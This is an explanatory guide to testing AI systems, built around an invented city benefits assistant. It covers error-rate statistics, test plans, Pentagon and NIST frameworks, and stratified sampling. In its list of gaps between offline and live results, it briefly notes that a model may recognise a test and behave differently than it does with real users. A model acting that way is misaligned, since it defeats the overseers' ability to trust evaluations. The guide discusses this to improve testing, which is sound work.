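# Testing AI systems before and after deployment: choosing test data, analysing outputs and testing in real use

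## What is tested, and why one test before release is not enough

Testing an AI system means running it on chosen inputs, judging the outputs, and using the results to decide whether to buy, release, change or withdraw it. Developers test a model during training. Companies that build products on the model test it again inside the product, and an organisation that uses the product may test it once more with its own staff and customers. Much of this testing is offline, which means it uses prepared inputs and happens away from live use. The best-known offline tests are benchmarks, which are fixed, shared sets of test items with a scoring rule, and people use them to compare models. A system can do well on benchmarks and badly in live use, partly because the system tested is seldom quite the same as the one people end up using.

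### The model, the system and the system in use

Suppose a city office runs a benefits assistant, a chat service where residents ask about housing support, child allowances and emergency payments. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that learned to write replies by training on a very large amount of text. The office bought access to the model from a supplier. It then wrote the instructions that precede every conversation, connected a database of current benefit rules and put a chat window on its website.

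Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them leave the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the office's standing instructions and rules database belong to the system, not the model. The EU AI Act draws the line in much the same place, since it requires a model to have further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. The distinction has also mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe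 a Chinese case in which the developers of the AlienChat app were convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their system had led the model to produce the material.

For testing, it helps to count the users as part of the system too. If a resident forgets to mention her lodger, the assistant may look up the right rule and still give her the wrong answer. From here on, "system" therefore means the model together with its instructions, tools, software, interface and users. The "system in use" is the system in its operating environment, which is the real setting with its actual users, inputs, equipment and procedures. An employee who plays a resident in a meeting room exercises most of the system, but unlike many real residents, she knows the jargon and doesn't risk eviction if the answer is wrong.

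Strictly speaking, a test result holds only for what the tester ran. The same model can perform worse in one setup than in another. *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns that a model may run in a degraded state because someone stored its parameters at lower precision, set up the conversation format wrongly or changed the supplier's configuration. It also warns that evaluators may not notice this from average scores. Failures in use can also be obvious. New York City's government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems that had looked capable in internal assessments.

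### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

People often run four terms for this work together as one phrase and use them loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to separate them in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), where evaluation is the broadest term. It means determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. The city office evaluates when it compares three suppliers' assistants on accuracy, price and accessibility before signing a contract. Testing is a kind of evaluation that measures a strictly specified characteristic by a repeatable procedure, such as putting 500 prepared questions to the assistant and counting the replies that match an agreed answer key. Interviewing residents about the assistant would be evaluation, but not testing in this sense.

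Verification is an evaluation of whether a product meets its specification. The contract requires a reply within five seconds and a link to the relevant rule, so the supplier checks that residents get both. Validation is an evaluation of whether the product suits its intended use. For example, the office checks whether people who ask about rent arrears find out what they can claim. NIST notes that validation requires knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's needs, which a model's developer often does not know. An assistant can therefore pass verification but fail validation if the specification left something out.

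None of this vocabulary is settled. NIST was still inviting comments on how to define all four terms when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, which many people would call a benchmark. Its terms for smaller units are more useful. A test item is one question or problem, and a trial is one attempt at it.

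### How AI differs from ordinary software

A programmer testing a payroll calculator knows what it should return for a given salary. She runs it, compares the result with the expected figure, and looks for the faulty line if the two differ. Every part of this routine is harder with a language model, though the contrast is easy to exaggerate.

Nobody can write down all the right outputs, so a complete list of them cannot serve as the test oracle, the software testers' term for whatever decides between right and wrong. A resident who types "can you help with my rent?" could get hundreds of replies that a good adviser would accept. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in such cases as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers is acceptable and that the range may depend on who is asking. *From Untestable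 to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) adds that human labellers may disagree about what is correct, and that a team using a ready-made model usually has no labelled examples for testing because it never needed any for training.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, points out that ordinary software rarely has a written specification either, so the difference between it and AI systems is probably one of degree. A payroll clerk can often see that a total is absurd, but a fluent and mostly correct paragraph about housing support may look fine to anyone who does not check the rule.

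Another difference is that the same input can produce different outputs. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how readily it picks a less likely piece. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the software should always pick the most likely piece. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating identical prompts at this setting gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and about 9% with llama3.1-8b. Both are small, old models, and differently worded outputs can still give the same answer. On a scale of word overlap where 1 means the same words, the outputs averaged 0.89 and 0.97 respectively.

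The variation comes mostly from how servers process requests, according to an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. This can alter the rounding in the arithmetic, and when two continuations are almost equally likely, a rounding difference may be enough to change which one the model picks. Engineers can remove the effect, but this slows the software down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for software that forces identical outputs, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported on its blog. Repeatable outputs make debugging easier, but they would help the city office less, because residents do not type identical sentences.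 In the repetition experiment, small changes to the prompt raised the share of distinct outputs to 57% and 27%, still at temperature zero. Outputs may also change when the supplier updates the model. Suppliers do this frequently, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes, and sometimes without a clear version number.

An item may therefore pass today and fail tomorrow even though nobody has changed the system, so one trial per item can mislead. Accuracy also doesn't measure how consistently a system succeeds on the same task. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average this over all tasks to get a score between 0 and 1. Suppose two assistants are both right 80% of the time on ten questions. One always gets the same eight right and the same two wrong, so each *p* is 1 or 0 and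 its consistency is 1. The other gets every question right in four attempts out of five, so each *p* is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.36. The office can find the first assistant's two bad topics and send those residents to the counter, but the second has no bad topic to single out. Across 15 models and a wider set of reliability measures, the same researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, though stronger models have come out since.

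Errors in AI systems are also hard to repair. Wiesbrock (2026) writes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no specific place in the code where a programmer could fix the error. Terragni lists partial remedies for language models, such as rewording the instructions, filtering the outputs or training the model further, but the root cause may lie in billions of parameters, and a change that fixes one answer can make others worse.

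This does not apply to every failure. If the rules database holds last year's rent ceiling, someone can fix the problem by correcting the entry. Much of any AI system is ordinary code with ordinary bugs, which is one reason to take seriously the argument in *AI Red Teaming*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that AI testing belongs under software testing. The standards body ISO (2025) has also published a specification that applies its existing software-testing standards to AI systems. These established methods still find ordinary bugs. But when errors come from the model itself, a tester can conclude little from a single wrong answer and needs to know how often such answers occur. A classifier that fails once in 10,000 cases may be satisfactory.

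An accuracy rate depends on the mix of inputs in the test data. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those proportions are reversed. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they differ from the accuracy a German customer would experience, which is 90.7% because Germany has about four cats for every three dogs.

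### The benefits assistant in numbers

The benefits assistant answers 10,000 questions a week. Most are routine, such as questions about opening hours or which form to use. Others concern the person's own case, and a few come from people in urgent hardship. The usage mix is the kinds of input and the share of each. A stratum is a group of inputs that testers sample and report on separately. Because the example is invented, we can know its true error rates.

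| Kind of question | Share of use | Questions a week | Error rate | Wrong answers a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| Person's own case | 25% | 2,500 | 6% | 150 |
| Urgent hardship | 5% | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 3.5% | 350 |

The overall error rate is the average of the rates for each kind of question, weighted by share of use: 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.4% + 1.5% + 0.6% = 3.5%. For the same assistant, a test set with equal numbers of each kind would give 6.7%, and one made up only of routine questions would give 2%. A wrong opening time and a wrong reply to a family facing eviction also each count as one error in the overall rate. Urgent questions make up 5% of use but about 17% of the errors, and presumably a larger share of the harm.

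A real office would not know these rates and would have to estimate them from a sample, a limited number of questions that stand in for the rest. Suppose it draws 400 of the week's questions at random, and an experienced adviser checks the replies and finds 14 wrong. The error rate in the sample is 3.5%, but another 400 questions might have produced 10 wrong replies, or 18. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of this chance variation. For a rate *p* in a random sample of *n* questions, it is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.9 percentage points here. Because of the square root, the office would need 1,600 questions to halve it.

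A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7% to 5.3%, about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The 95% means that if the office drew a hundred such samples and built an interval from each, around 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report a measure of uncertainty like this with every result, and NIST has warned that common ways of reporting benchmarks can misstate the uncertainty.

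The same 400 questions are much less useful for estimating the error rate for people in hardship, because only about 20 of the questions will be urgent. If the true error rate for those is 12%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and there is an 8% chance that all 20 replies are right. The test would then show no errors in the assistant's weakest area.

### Why offline scores and live results differ

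A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions are sampled. If the office had taken its 400 questions from a staff training manual, the interval would have been just as narrow, but the score would have had little to do with how the system performs for residents. Whether a result carries over from test conditions to real ones is a separate question, which researchers call external validity. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) want measurement to continue after release, mainly because most tests before release take place in controlled settings that leave out how people will really use the system. Six gaps can separate an offline score from results in use. Several may be present at once, and they can partly cancel out, so a live error rate close to the offline one does not prove that the offline test was sound.

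- Different inputs: residents ask things that the test set lacks, or ask them in other proportions.
- A different configuration: the office runs the model with other instructions, tools, settings or software than the testers did.
- Different scoring: the test's scoring rule accepts replies that would fail a resident, or rejects replies that would have helped.
- People's behaviour: residents leave out facts, misread replies, give up halfway or trust the assistant too much.
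- A model that recognises a test: it picks up cues in the test inputs and behaves differently from the way it does with residents.
- Change over time: benefit rules, residents' questions and the supplier's model all move on after the test.

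## Planning the sequence of tests from model to live use

No single test can close all six gaps. Putting prepared questions to a model is quick and cheap, but it doesn't show how residents read the replies. A trial with residents does, but it is an expensive way to find out that the model misreads tables. A test plan therefore combines several tests, usually with the cheap ones first, and specifies in advance what will follow from each result.

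### Starting from the decision

Planning works better when it starts with the decisions the tests will inform, rather than with whatever tests are at hand, such as a benchmark whose score the supplier already advertises. The city office has to choose a model, decide whether to open the assistant to the public, and later decide whether to accept each of the supplier's updates. A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change one of these decisions.

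Each test that remains needs a question, data, a measure, a pass mark and a consequence of failure. If the decision is whether to open the assistant to the public, the question might be how often it answers wrongly. The data could be 400 past enquiries, and the measure could be the share of replies that an experienced adviser judges wrong. If the pass mark is 5% or less and the assistant fails, the launch waits until someone has fixed the problem and the assistant has passed a new test.

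The office should write all this down before it runs the test. After a disappointing result of 6%, someone will suggest that the questions were unusually hard or that a few of the errors hardly count. Some of these objections may be right, but nobody would have looked for them if the result had been 4%. Military testers have long worked this way. According to the National Academies, the US Air Force's master plans for testing contain thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points.

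Developers also have to be prepared to stop a release if a model misses the pass mark. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Stopping a release is costly, but it is presumably easier if the standard already exists than if the people urging delay have to argue for one at the last minute.

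### The Defense Department's four layers

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides AI testing into four areas: the model, its integration into a system, the people who use the system, and the system's performance on realistic missions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises all four, notes that they overlap, and recommends that some of the work on each start early and continue after release. The areas are therefore not strict stages, but taken in order, each can reveal faults that the one before it cannot.

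Model testing uses data that the developers set aside during training. It can reveal that a model is inaccurate, biased or overly sensitive to small changes in its input. But as the guidebook points out, a model trained on unrepresentative data may look effective if the test data are unrepresentative too.

In systems integration, engineers join the model to the other software and hardware. The guidebook recommends waiting until the AI component has completed its tests alone and the rest of the system is stable, then adding AI components step by step and testing often. Parts that work separately can behave unexpectedly together, and even a dirty camera lens may reduce a model's accuracy. In the city office, the rules database might hold weekly amounts while the model's answers present them as monthly ones. Each would pass a separate test, but residents would get wrong answers.

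Tests of human-systems integration check whether people can use the system well. CDAO lists 13 topics, including whether users can predict what the system will do, know its limits and trust it about as much as its performance deserves. The guidebook calls for training to be assessed on representative soldiers, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews", and for testers to check whether users can still understand information when their workload suddenly rises. Some effects on users take time to appear. People often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks, so an adviser who checks every reply carefully in the first week may be skimming by the third month. CDAO knew of no ready-made measures for two of the topics, explanations of the AI's reasoning and unexpected group behaviour.

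CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines operational testing as evaluating a system on representative missions, in a realistic environment and against realistic adversaries. For the benefits assistant, these adversaries may be people who try to trick it into approving claims. Operational testing is the only stage that combines the actual inputs, equipment, time pressure and users. According to the guidebook, an AI system's behaviour in operational use is likely to differ significantly from its behaviour in the laboratory. The guidebook therefore suggests fielding a system in phases and agreeing on performance thresholds that trigger intervention after it is fielded.

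The guidebook is advice, but the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual that the department's components must follow. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and anyone bound by it should check for a later version. It requires testers to evaluate a model together with the other components and the people using it, and to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit different hardware. However, it excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, until test procedures for it mature. The first release of the guidebook also leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions. A city office can use the order of the layers, but it won't find a settled military procedure for testing a chat assistant.

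### A component that passes alone and fails once integrated

Software for running language models provides unusually clear examples of integration failures. A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. Language models can now write kernels, and developers usually test each kernel alone by checking its output on made-up inputs and timing it. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such kernels in complete models.

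One kernel was much faster than the original code when it ran alone, but it made the whole model slower. The test timed both versions accurately, but it made them fetch their inputs from the chip's main memory, which the new kernel did more efficiently. Inside the model, the previous step had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the cache, a small and much faster store. The original code benefited from this, and the new kernel lost its advantage.

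Another kernel had a bug that made it read slightly past the end of its data. It passed the test because the neighbouring memory happened to be accessible, but in the full model the same read could land in forbidden memory and crash the program. A third kind of kernel worked correctly but sped up only the phase in which a model reads the user's prompt, not the phase in which it writes its reply piece by piece.

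Zeng and colleagues divide evaluation into four steps. They test a kernel alone, test it again with real inputs and safety checks, install it in the target model, and finally measure the patched model on its full workload. They accept a kernel only if the model with it installed still gives correct results and runs faster by a set minimum. On ten language-model workloads, this process made the complete models on average 3.91 times as fast as their ordinary, unoptimised code on one type of chip, and 6.98 times as fast on a newer type. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from testing inside the model, and the researchers give examples of the failures but don't count how common they are. Even one such failure shows that passing the isolated test doesn't guarantee that a kernel will work in the assembled system. The researchers still keep the isolated test because it quickly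 rules out bad candidates.

### ARIA and TEVV-Athlon

In its pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST (2025) tested chat applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and then filled in a questionnaire. The tasks were to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, to plan a meal around someone's dietary needs, and to plan a trip.

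The name "model testing" is a little misleading, because even at this level NIST tested complete applications rather than bare models. ARIA therefore has no separate layer for integration, and a fault at any level could come from the model or the software around it. Red-teaming has its own level in ARIA, whereas the Pentagon's frameworks treat it as one method among several. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, while the two levels with human testers can also reveal unanticipated effects.

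NIST combined the judgements of expert annotators with the testers' own answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

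The rows cover different applications and tasks, so they can't be meaningfully compared with each other, but within each row the results differ by test level. The television guide did worst with ordinary users. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, and its risk score was lower even when people tried to break its rules. This may be because the eight fixed prompts contained many hazards, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for food "the more raw, the better". Ordinary users probably mention fewer of these at once.

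In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three level scores, so good results at two levels cannot offset a bad result at the third. If NIST had averaged the three scores, the meal planner would have scored 4.16.

These numbers come from a small pilot with 508 annotated conversations in total, and the levels do not measure quite the same thing. The model-testing score uses only annotators' judgements, whereas the other two also include the testers' opinions. These can differ considerably. In the meal planner's field test, the annotators' judgements gave a risk score of 3.56 and the users' answers gave 2.03. Some of the disagreement between levels may therefore come from who did the judging.

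NIST's newer proposal, the TEVV-Athlon framework, does not prescribe any levels. It is a method for designing an assessment, and it has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists:

1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the tests.
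3. Apply and measure: it runs them and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it interprets the results for the people who have to make a decision.

The product is a tailored assessment, also called a TEVV-Athlon. In NIST's terms, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the benefits assistant, an Event could be an afternoon in which residents try it out, and a Tool could be the questionnaire they complete. The data might go into a Block on whether residents understood the replies. Data from another Event, such as a review by advisers, could go into the same Block, which would show whether the two sets of results agree.

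Because the framework is so flexible, two offices could both follow it and produce assessments that nobody can compare, or an office could choose objectives that its system is sure to meet. Marks, a consultant on technology risk, still sees the flexibility as a strength, because he has watched organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. Before relying on any result, he would ask what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose its measures, what assumptions or limitations affected the results and what it did not test. The comment period on the draft closed on October 6, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a later version by early December.

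### A one-page plan for the benefits assistant

The office will pass the assembled assistant only if at most 5% of its replies are wrong overall and at most 8% are wrong on urgent questions. Urgent questions need their own limit because they are too rare to affect the overall rate much. If the error rates stayed at 2% on routine questions and 6% on questions about people's own cases, the assistant could get 42% of urgent questions wrong before the overall rate reached 5%.

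| Decision | Question | Data | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model to buy | Can the model apply a rule placed in front of it? | 200 prepared questions, each with the relevant rule | At most 5% wrong | Drop the model |
| Whether to start trials with residents | Does the assembled assistant answer correctly? | 400 past enquiries in the usual mix, plus 400 urgent ones | At most 5% wrong overall and 8% on urgent questions | Overall: fix and retest. Urgent: send these questions to an adviser |
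| Whether to launch | Do residents know what to do next? | 50 residents with realistic problems | At least 45 name the right next step | Rewrite the replies and try again with other residents |
| Whether to offer it to everyone | Do the results hold for live questions? | A shadow run, then a small share of residents | The same 5% and 8% | Go back to the previous service |
| Whether to accept an update | Has the update made the replies worse? | Past enquiries, plus some new ones | The same 5% and 8% | Keep the old version |

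In a shadow run, the assistant answers live questions, but residents see only the adviser's reply. Running the tests in the order of the rows limits the wasted work and harm if the assistant fails. A model that cannot apply a rule is ruled out before anyone connects it to the database, and no resident acts on the assistant's advice until an adviser has checked 800 of its replies.

The example's true error rates are known, so we can calculate how the second test would probably go. The assistant would get about 14 of the 400 mixed enquiries wrong. The pass mark allows 20 errors, so the assistant would pass this part about 19 times out of 20. It would get about 48 of the 400 urgent questions wrong. The pass mark for these allows 32 errors, so the assistant would fail more than 99 times out of 100. If the office had relied on the 20 or so urgent questions in the mixed sample, the pass mark would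 have allowed one error, and the assistant would have passed 29% of the time.

Under the plan, urgent questions now go to an adviser. That leaves the assistant with 9,500 questions a week, of which it gets 290 wrong, or 3.1%. The plan works only if the assistant recognises urgent questions. For example, someone who asks when the office opens tomorrow may be facing eviction that afternoon. The fallback therefore needs its own test, with a pass mark for the share of urgent questions that reach an adviser.

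An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 8% on urgent questions would pass about half the time, so if 8% is the most the office can tolerate, it should set the pass mark below 8%.

### Fixed stages or continuous testing

The plan requires the system to pass each stage of testing before moving to the next, whereas the Defense Department's guidebook recommends moving away from testing as a series of separate events. It argues that AI systems change often and that each change can alter their behaviour, so testing should run from the earliest design work through to daily use. It also calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". That is too strong for the city office, which can keep its own instructions and database unchanged during a test. But the office can't always stop the supplier from changing the model, so a pass in March may be weak evidence of how the assistant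 will behave when residents use it in June.

Security is another reason to keep testing. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a shift to continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Because it concerns security, it is more relevant to attacks on the assistant than to ordinary mistakes about rent ceilings. The law also requires monitoring for some systems.

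The main objection to continuous testing is the staff time it takes. If an adviser needs three minutes to check a reply, the 800 replies in the second test take 40 hours. The office can probably spare that before the launch and after a major update, but doing it every week would take up a full-time adviser. The guidebook acknowledges that many programmes lack the time, money or staff for the testing that AI systems need, and it suggests automating more of it. Gates also slow down repairs, and staff should be able to correct last year's rent ceiling without waiting for a quarterly test.

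Frequent testing also makes it easier to tune a system to its own tests. Suppose the staff try 20 new wordings of the assistant's instructions and run each on the same 400 urgent questions. None of the wordings changes the true error rate of 12%. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will still typically score about 9% by luck. The staff would keep that version and believe that they had removed a quarter of the errors, but on new questions the error rate would still be about 12%. Marks reports that NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft warns of the same danger, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

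The usual protection is to keep some test questions away from the people who improve the system. The Pentagon's manual allows developers and testers to share one test set, but it also requires an independent set that developers never see and that has no items in common with the others. The independent set should include unfamiliar and faulty inputs and grow over time. NIST applies the same idea in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. According to NIST's road map (2026), the programme tests models on hidden data in a closed environment so that the test items cannot leak into training.

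Developers learn most from seeing exactly which replies were wrong, but once they have seen them, those questions are no longer hidden and the office has to find new ones for the next decision. The office therefore has good reason to use both approaches. It can run an automatic test on a shared set of questions after every change, however small, and let the staff study each failure. It can save the hidden questions and the adviser's 40 hours for the launch and major updates.

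## Drawing a test set that matches real use

The office's plan calls for 400 past enquiries "in the usual mix", but that mix can be hard to collect. If staff pick the questions themselves, they will tend to choose memorable ones. Survey statisticians developed a remedy for this long before AI.

### From the operating environment to a weighted score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the operating environment: who uses the system, what they ask, in which languages and under what conditions.
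2. Divide the possible inputs into strata that don't overlap and together cover everything.
3. Estimate each stratum's share of use.
4. Draw inputs at random within each stratum, run the system on them and judge the outputs.
5. Multiply each stratum's error rate by its share of use, and add up the results.

If stratum *h* has share *W*ₕ and an error rate of *p*ₕ among its *n*ₕ test questions, the overall estimate is the sum of *W*ₕ*p*ₕ. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of *W*ₕ²*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ. Weighting corrects for having too many or too few questions from a stratum. It can't correct for a stratum whose test questions are all easy, so the random draw in step 4 is as important as the weighting.

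How finely to divide the inputs is a matter of judgement. Wiesbrock would keep dividing until any two inputs in the same stratum are about equally likely to fail, though he concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically. Convenience also affects the choice of strata. In *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026), a search engine's developers compared several ways of grouping queries and chose a classifier that fitted more easily into their existing software over the method that reduced the variance most. This is often a reasonable compromise, because badly chosen strata make the overall estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as each stratum's share is right.

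Some strata should have a separate result even if they barely affect the average. Wiesbrock imagines a system that detects people on railway tracks and may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the system roughly meets the requirement on average, but it misses people with dark skin at twice the allowed rate. He would therefore apply the requirement to each group, just as the office set a separate limit for urgent questions.

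### What 900 questions can establish

Suppose the advisers can check 900 replies, which takes 45 hours at three minutes each. The office draws 300 questions from each stratum, and the results match the true rates: 6 wrong replies to routine questions, 18 to questions about people's own cases and 36 to urgent ones. That makes 60 errors in 900, or 6.7%, which would put the assistant over the 5% limit for its overall error rate. Weighting each stratum's error rate by its share of use gives the true overall rate of 3.5%, which is within the limit.

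The office could divide the 900 questions in other ways:

| How the office draws the 900 | Routine | Own case | Urgent | Standard error, overall | Standard error, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 630 | about 225 | about 45 | 0.61 points | 4.8 points |
| In proportion to use | 630 | 225 | 45 | 0.61 points | 4.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 508 | 308 | 84 | 0.58 points | 3.5 points |
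| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.67 points | 1.9 points |

*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that stratifying in proportion to use gives an overall estimate at least as precise as one from a simple random sample of the same size. The total variance is the variance within the strata plus the variance between their averages, and stratifying removes the second part. For the benefits assistant, the second part is only 2% of the total, so the gain is too small to show after rounding.

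Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of questions. It makes each stratum's sample proportional to its share of use times the standard deviation of its results, which for right-or-wrong scoring is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). But the office doesn't know *p* before testing. To estimate *p*, *ReLE* (2026), a system for evaluating Chinese language models, first runs a pilot on 5% of each stratum. If a small pilot finds no errors in a stratum, the formula would allot that stratum no further questions. To avoid this, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, never set a stratum's estimated failure rate below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of cases already tested.

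For the office, equal numbers are the better choice. They raise the overall standard error only from 0.61 to 0.67 points and reduce the standard error for urgent questions from 4.8 to 1.9. If the test finds the true rate of 12% on 300 urgent questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.3% to 15.7%. The whole interval lies above the 8% limit, so the office can conclude that the assistant fails. With 45 questions, the same rate would give an interval from about 2.5% to 21.5%, which extends well below and well above the limit, so the office could not tell whether the assistant passes.

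A real test would rarely give exactly 12%. If the test were repeated many times, the interval would lie entirely above 8% in about 60% of repetitions with 300 urgent questions, and in about 8% of repetitions with 45. Equal numbers therefore make a clear result likely, but not certain.

Equal numbers also take longer to collect. Urgent questions make up 5% of use, so the office has to sort about 6,000 enquiries to find 300 of them. At ten seconds per enquiry, this takes nearly 17 hours on top of the checking. A program could do the sorting, but any urgent question it labelled routine would go into the wrong stratum, and the assistant may well misread the same questions. Staff should at least read a random sample of the enquiries labelled routine and correct the strata if they find urgent ones there.

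### Where the shares come from

The best source of test cases is usually a log of the system in use that covers both busy and quiet weeks. A benefits office that samples only the first week of April may collect little except questions about the new rates.

A system not yet in use has no such log. The office can start from its records of telephone calls and counter visits, though people may ask a chat window different questions from those they ask a person. A survey can reach residents who never contact the office, but the questions they expect to ask may differ from the ones they later type.

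A pilot gives more direct evidence. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is a real counterpart of the benefits assistant. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services in two public pilots. The Government Digital Service then added the assistant to the GOV.UK app on March 26 without publicising it, partly to observe how people used it in real conditions. People who try an unadvertised feature are probably more confident with technology than the average user, so even shares measured this way may need correcting later.

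Public collections of real conversations are a poor substitute if the system has a narrow purpose. They can also lose their original mix of requests when researchers turn them into tests. *K-Bench* (2026), a test based on scientists' actual requests to AI agents, describes several such cases. WildBench took 1,024 tasks from more than a million chat logs, but chose them for being challenging. RealClawBench tries to preserve the mix of its source, programmers' sessions with AI agents, but can keep a task only if someone can write an automatic check for it. K-Bench keeps the tasks that nobody can check automatically, so it relies entirely on judges for its scores. The office would face the same choice with enquiries that lack a short agreed answer. Dropping them would remove many questions about people's own cases but keep those about opening hours.

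If there are no usable records, the office has to rely on expert judgement. It could ask several experienced advisers separately what share of enquiries is urgent, then check whether their disagreement affects the decision to launch. Suppose their answers range from 5% to 10%, and any extra urgent questions replace routine ones. The overall error rate would then be between 3.5% and 4.0%. The urgent share would have to reach 20% before the overall rate hit the 5% limit, so the advisers don't need to settle their disagreement before the launch. The error rate within each stratum doesn't depend on the shares, so once the office has better figures, it can recalculate the overall rate without checking more replies.

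### Wiesbrock's model of an operating domain

Three strata may be enough for a benefits office, but an automatic train meets too many combinations of track, weather, signals and traffic for anyone to list each one with its probability. Wiesbrock's report describes a way to calculate these probabilities from a smaller set of facts. He calls the environment a system is designed for its "operational design domain", and he calls his model of that environment a "probabilistically extended ontology".

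An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. In the train example, a line is urban, regional, freight or high-speed, and consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. The ontology also covers the weather, signals, stations, roads that cross the track, and woods. The modeller divides each measurement into classes, such as "short" and "long", so that every possible scene belongs to exactly one combination of classes. These combinations serve as very fine strata.

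The modeller then adds marginal distributions, which give the frequency of each value of one property, regardless of the others. In the example, 10% of lines are urban, 40% carry freight, and left and right bends are equally common. Such figures are relatively easy to find. A weather service can supply the frequency of snow in Germany, but the frequency of snow on a curved freight line at dusk would be much harder to find.

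Multiplying the marginal distributions together would treat the properties as independent, which gives absurd results. Suppose 60% of days are warm and it snows on 5% of all days. Multiplication would make 3% of days both warm and snowy. The modeller therefore states as a dependency that snow doesn't fall in warm weather, and an algorithm looks for probabilities that respect both this rule and the marginal distributions:

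| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Cold | 5% | 35% | 40% |
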